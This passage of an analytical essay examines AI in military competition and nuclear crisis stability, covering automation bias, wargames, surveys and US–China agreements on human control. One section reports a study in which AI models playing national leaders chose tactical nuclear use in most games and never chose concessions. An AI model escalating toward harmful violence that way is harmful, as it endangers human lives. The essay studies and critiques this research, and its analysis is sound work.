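Horowitz and the defense analyst Lauren Kahn made a related argument in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (*Foreign Affairs*, September 2025), urging the United States to treat AI competition with China as a marathon instead of a sprint toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds human cognition. They point out that researchers can't agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows where the finish line would be. They also return to Horowitz's 2018 comparison to the combustion engine. The German engineer Nikolaus Otto invented the modern version in 1876, but companies around the world profited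 from it, and Ford dominated the early car market through better production rather than better engines. They cite industry surveys in which 88 percent of AI pilot projects never reached production, and contrast Washington's interest in AGI with China's plan for widespread AI adoption in particular industries by 2027.

Part of their case is now out of date. They thought superintelligence was probably not imminent and listed shallow reasoning among the weaknesses of the best language models, but models have since improved so much that the list no longer describes them well. Their argument about adoption holds up better, because even a very capable model does little for a government that hasn't worked out how to use it.

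Governments may still behave as if the finish line exists. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Biden administration officials grew increasingly worried about AGI after ChatGPT's release. Policy circles in Washington adopted the ideas that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. In 2024 a bipartisan commission that advises Congress on China called for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Anyone who holds these beliefs has a reason to fear even a small lead by a rival.

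German leaders in 1914 were also acting on a forecast about Russia. In the 2017 forum, the historian Stephen Schuker argues that they had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army and railways. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who introduced the debate, thinks their fears were not unreasonable. On either view, the forecast drove German policy. So although showing that AI has no finish line is a good argument against racing, it offers little protection if the people in charge believe there is one.

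The lack of a finish line also doesn't make the competition harmless. Writers in Lawfare reject the race metaphor because military AI development has no fixed endpoint, but they still describe it as a continuing accumulation of dangerous capabilities.

### The lancers of August

Lieutenant General Michael Groen of the US Marine Corps, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, drew a very different lesson from 1914. Breaking Defense's *JAIC Chief Asks* recounts his remarks at an online forum, where he described cavalrymen who charged machine guns with lances. Their commanders had ridden in trains and used telephones but had not thought through how industry would change the battlefield. Groen worried about the modern equivalent, which he said would be using traditional methods of planning and command against an enemy equipped with AI.

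He was speaking from experience as an intelligence officer. Staffs briefed commanders with slides made the day before, and sent small units into dangerous places without current intelligence. Units could usually survive this against the Taliban, he said, but not against a modern army. He wanted AI to take over much of the slow staff work so that American forces could act faster than their enemy, and he urged the military to "act now."

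Groen was looking at the battles of August, which show what happens to an army that adapts too slowly. Horowitz's readers usually think of the diplomacy of July, which shows how preparations for speed can make a crisis harder to control. Either lesson alone supports a policy that the other warns against. Groen's advice would help an army already at war, but if two rivals both follow it, they may create the pressure Robert Work described, in which each automates because it expects the other to.

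Scharre draws on both lessons. He told Rodriguez that cavalry officers were not enthusiastic about tanks either, and that armies gain most from a new technology by working out how to use it. But he also warned of an "arms race in speed" and said he did not know how anyone could put a speed limit on war.

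## Whether faster AI systems make crises more dangerous

Scharre's worry about an arms race in speed assumes that faster machines leave leaders less time to think. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, asks whether AI will undermine strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear powers feel no pressure to start or widen a war, so war happens only if someone deliberately chooses it. He finds plausible arguments on both sides and too little evidence to settle the question.

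### Fast decisions and fast weapons

Combat at machine speed could change how leaders think, as well as make them fear a quick defeat. Horowitz draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who distinguished quick, intuitive judgment (System 1) from slower, deliberate thought (System 2). Leaders under time pressure tend to rely on System 1. Hypersonic missiles would also rush leaders, but AI gives rushed leaders a ready-made answer to accept.

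The same technology could give leaders more time, because software may recognize a missile launch sooner than people can. Suppose a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive, officers need 8 minutes to detect and confirm the launch, and an order to respond takes 5 minutes to reach the forces. That leaves the leader 12 minutes to decide. If software cuts detection and confirmation to 3 minutes, the leader has 17. If the enemy then deploys a missile that arrives in 15 minutes, the leader has 7.

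The figures are invented, but they illustrate two kinds of speed that are easy to confuse. The speed of weapons determines how long a government has before an attack hits, and the speed of decisions determines how much of that time it spends collecting and sorting information. AI mostly affects the speed of decisions, so its effect on a crisis depends a good deal on how leaders use the time it saves.

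Leaders may use faster AI systems to attack sooner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help find targets. With it, an Army unit of twenty people matched a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Commanders used the time saved in choosing targets to make more strikes. But they were already at war, and a president deciding whether to start one might use the extra time differently, unless he feared that his opponent would use it to strike first.

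In cyberwarfare, an attack can cross a network almost as soon as a person or program decides to launch it. A fast cyber clash could set off a slower war, even though armies still need days to move, which leaves time for diplomacy. If automated defenses on both sides retaliated against an intrusion, each government could lose part of its communications and early warning within minutes. Leaders would still have days before their ground forces were ready, but they would have less information during that time, and each side might believe that the other had struck first.

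Such a clash would be especially dangerous where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, because an attack on one could disable the other. Horowitz treats shared systems as a complication, but he doubts that a rapid conventional defeat would by itself undermine nuclear deterrence, because nuclear war plans already assume that a conventional war is going badly and that time is short.

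### Will states hand over control?

An algorithm that watches for nuclear attack would have to learn from simulated data, since there is no large set of real attacks to train it on. An enemy might also hack or deceive it. Horowitz worries that a government that trusted such a system completely could remove the officers who watch for errors, leaving nobody to recognize a false alarm as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. Even if the officers stayed, they might stop questioning the system.

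Yet Horowitz asks why a military would automate early warning. Armed forces want their systems to work, test them strictly, and dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons. Leaders also avoid limiting their own options in a conflict. In 2022 the US Defense Department committed to keeping a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. People also make mistakes, particularly when they are tired or angry, and good software might prevent some of those mistakes.

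People also disagree about whether better surveillance would make crises more dangerous. Drones could follow the trucks that carry mobile missiles, and sensors in narrow seas could detect submarines on their way to the open ocean. A country that thought its enemy could find its missiles and submarines might feel pressure to fire first. But a truck can move between the sighting and the strike. Underwater drones have limited power and poor communications, and covering even a narrow passage would take a huge number of sensors.

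Putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles would give up control more directly. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described a Russian underwater vehicle of this kind, now called Poseidon, although its status is disputed. The American general responsible for bombers said in 2016 that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, partly because of its nuclear mission. Horowitz thinks most countries will feel the same, but admits that Russia is a large exception. He also sees a case for uncrewed vehicles, because a country with few nuclear weapons might be surer that it could retaliate if some of them could stay at sea or in the air for months.

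Leaders may have a reason to automate besides speed. In *AI Arms and Influence*, the King's College London strategist Payne (2026) cites 2025 experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, which suggest that automation may make a nuclear threat more credible because people have less control over carrying it out. A leader who wanted to frighten an enemy could therefore choose automation even though it makes an accident harder to stop.

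Horowitz tries to reconcile the optimists and the pessimists by suggesting that they may be right at different times. What matters, in his account, is the gap between how well a technology works and how well its users think it works. He describes three stages:

- **Overconfidence.** Enthusiasm runs ahead of performance, and users are prone to automation bias. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid had not flagged, and followed its advice against other indicators that were entirely valid. He considers this the most dangerous stage, because a military might trust an early-warning algorithm too soon or take chances in a crisis because it overrates its surveillance.
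- **Distrust.** Accidents and disappointment lower expectations while the technology keeps improving. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though better designs were ready, which probably hurt their army. Distrust has its own dangers in a nuclear crisis, since an officer who ignores a good algorithm may fail to recognize a false warning.
- **Calibration.** With knowledge and experience, users come to expect roughly what the technology can deliver. Horowitz thinks training can speed this up.

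Too little trust in an automated system can also cause deaths. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The stages are a rough guide. Some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a burst of hype, and an early accident can turn a military against a useful tool. Horowitz adds that slight distrust of a good missile-warning algorithm might be healthy, because it guards against automation bias. The stages are also hard to apply during a crisis, because an overconfident officer may feel as sure as a well-calibrated one.

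Horowitz argues, as he and his colleagues did in 2019, that states confident in their second-strike capability will take fewer risks with AI, and he now treats this as the most important factor. He suggests this may be why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in the most important nuclear tasks. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might find automation more tempting. Russia's interest could come from having weaker conventional forces than the United States, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

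The argument is plausible, but Russia is a difficult case for it. Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, so Horowitz has to attribute its behavior to weakness in its other forces. Anyone testing the claim would need to measure a government's confidence separately from its appetite for automation. Otherwise, the claim could fit every case. Domestic politics complicates it further, because an autocrat who fears that his officers would disobey a launch order might prefer an algorithm even if his arsenal is secure.

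Horowitz leaves this question to future research. He stresses that militaries have barely begun to bring AI into nuclear systems, and that the evidence so far hardly supports even a tentative conclusion about the result. He also limits the article to algorithms built for specific tasks. AI agents can now follow broad instructions, so some of the technology militaries may adopt falls outside his analysis.

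### Experiments on people and machines

Researchers have no record of real crises to study, so they have used wargames, surveys and simulations. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes two tabletop exercises held in early 2023 to study how people respond to an enemy that has AI. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, played the leaders of Green State, a nuclear power whose ally had a territorial dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State.

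The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups. One received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple was using it. Everything else was the same, including Purple's moves, which the researchers had scripted to escalate from a crisis to limited strikes and then to conventional attacks across the region.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how forcefully they responded to the opening crisis, which parts of Purple's military networks they attacked, or how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. In the last round, however, the players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, while those who didn't know chose more aggressive conventional attacks, hoping that a decisive blow would end the fighting.

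That result fits the worry that hidden capabilities make governments assume the worst, but it is weak evidence because the researchers made several comparisons, and one could easily look significant by chance. The findings of no difference are also weak. With 29 players in two groups, a standard test would miss a fairly large effect (three-quarters of a standard deviation) about half the time. Both groups also faced an enemy with AI, so the exercise could not test whether AI makes people escalate. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more players, fewer of them American, and a comparison with a rival that has no AI. These data are too weak to support its conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilize a crisis as to destabilize it.

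In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how people respond to advice from AI by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

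People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people who knew the least about AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate background, and 16 percent for those with the most. This matches the theory that people with a little knowledge trust AI too much and become warier as they learn more.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets changed their answers 14 percent of the time, and the public 23 percent. The cadets' trust was roughly well calibrated, since they were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI.

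Skill at the task may explain part of the gap. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77 percent right and the comparison group 52 percent, which is barely better than guessing between two options, so the comparison group had little to lose by taking advice. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. The experiments suggest that training and experience affect how people use AI advice, but they can't show what a commander would do after a misidentification, with lives at stake and an enemy responding.

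In early 2026 Payne reported on 21 simulated nuclear crises with no human players. Three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival powers over a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

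Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved concessions or surrender. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser but still extreme step, and a rule that simulated accidents escalated it to all-out war. Only the side that had the accident was told about it, so the attack looked deliberate to its opponent.

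GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. It lost every game without one and won 75 percent of those with one. Its median peak on the game's escalation scale was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, where 450 marked the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 marked all-out war. A model that looks restrained in one test may therefore be dangerous in another. The deadline meant that a losing position would become final after a certain turn, which is closer to Germany's fear in 1914 that its chance to win was slipping away than to a flash war. The games with deadlines therefore did not test the effect of machine speed.

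The rules of the game also encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He also warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. No human players faced the same scenarios, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since. The simulation shows that some capable models could recommend nuclear escalation under certain rules, but not how often current models would do so or whether a president would follow that advice.

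### Two agreements to reduce the danger

Horowitz thinks governments should act before they have better evidence. He proposes confidence-building measures, which are arrangements between rivals meant to prevent accidental war. These are usually less formal than arms control treaties and can include sharing information, admitting observers, agreeing on rules for military encounters and limiting the readiness of forces. They depend on both sides wanting to avoid an accidental war.

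One proposal would commit nuclear powers to human control of launch decisions. They could still use AI to detect missiles, but not to launch them automatically. The United States and China took a step in this direction in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Ford (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that this addressed the danger most people think of first, that leaders will let a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war. It does less about automation bias, since a launch that a president orders because of a false computer warning is still under human control. And if Horowitz is right about second-strike capability, the countries most tempted by automatic launch will be the least willing to sign such an agreement.

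His other proposal is an autonomous incidents agreement, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. That agreement used notification and information sharing to keep naval encounters from escalating, and Horowitz says it reduced the risk only mildly. A modern version would encourage governments to tell each other about the autonomous systems they deploy. If one malfunctioned, its owner could more easily persuade the other side that it was an accident. Horowitz expects this to work best in peacetime. Nobody can see from outside how autonomous a vehicle is, and governments may fear that sharing information will reveal their capabilities or help a rival improve its own.

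Xi met Donald Trump at the White House in September 2026. In China's account of the meeting, reported by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi said the two countries could continue a dialogue on AI and work together to prevent its misuse. The two leaders also agreed to open a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but expected competition to hinder cooperation.

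The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that people should always be involved in military decisions and that superintelligence "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions." This goes beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The ban on autonomy, as Bessent described it, also applies only to major actions, so it might not cover a patrol drone that rams another by mistake, which is the kind of accident an autonomous incidents agreement is meant to contain.
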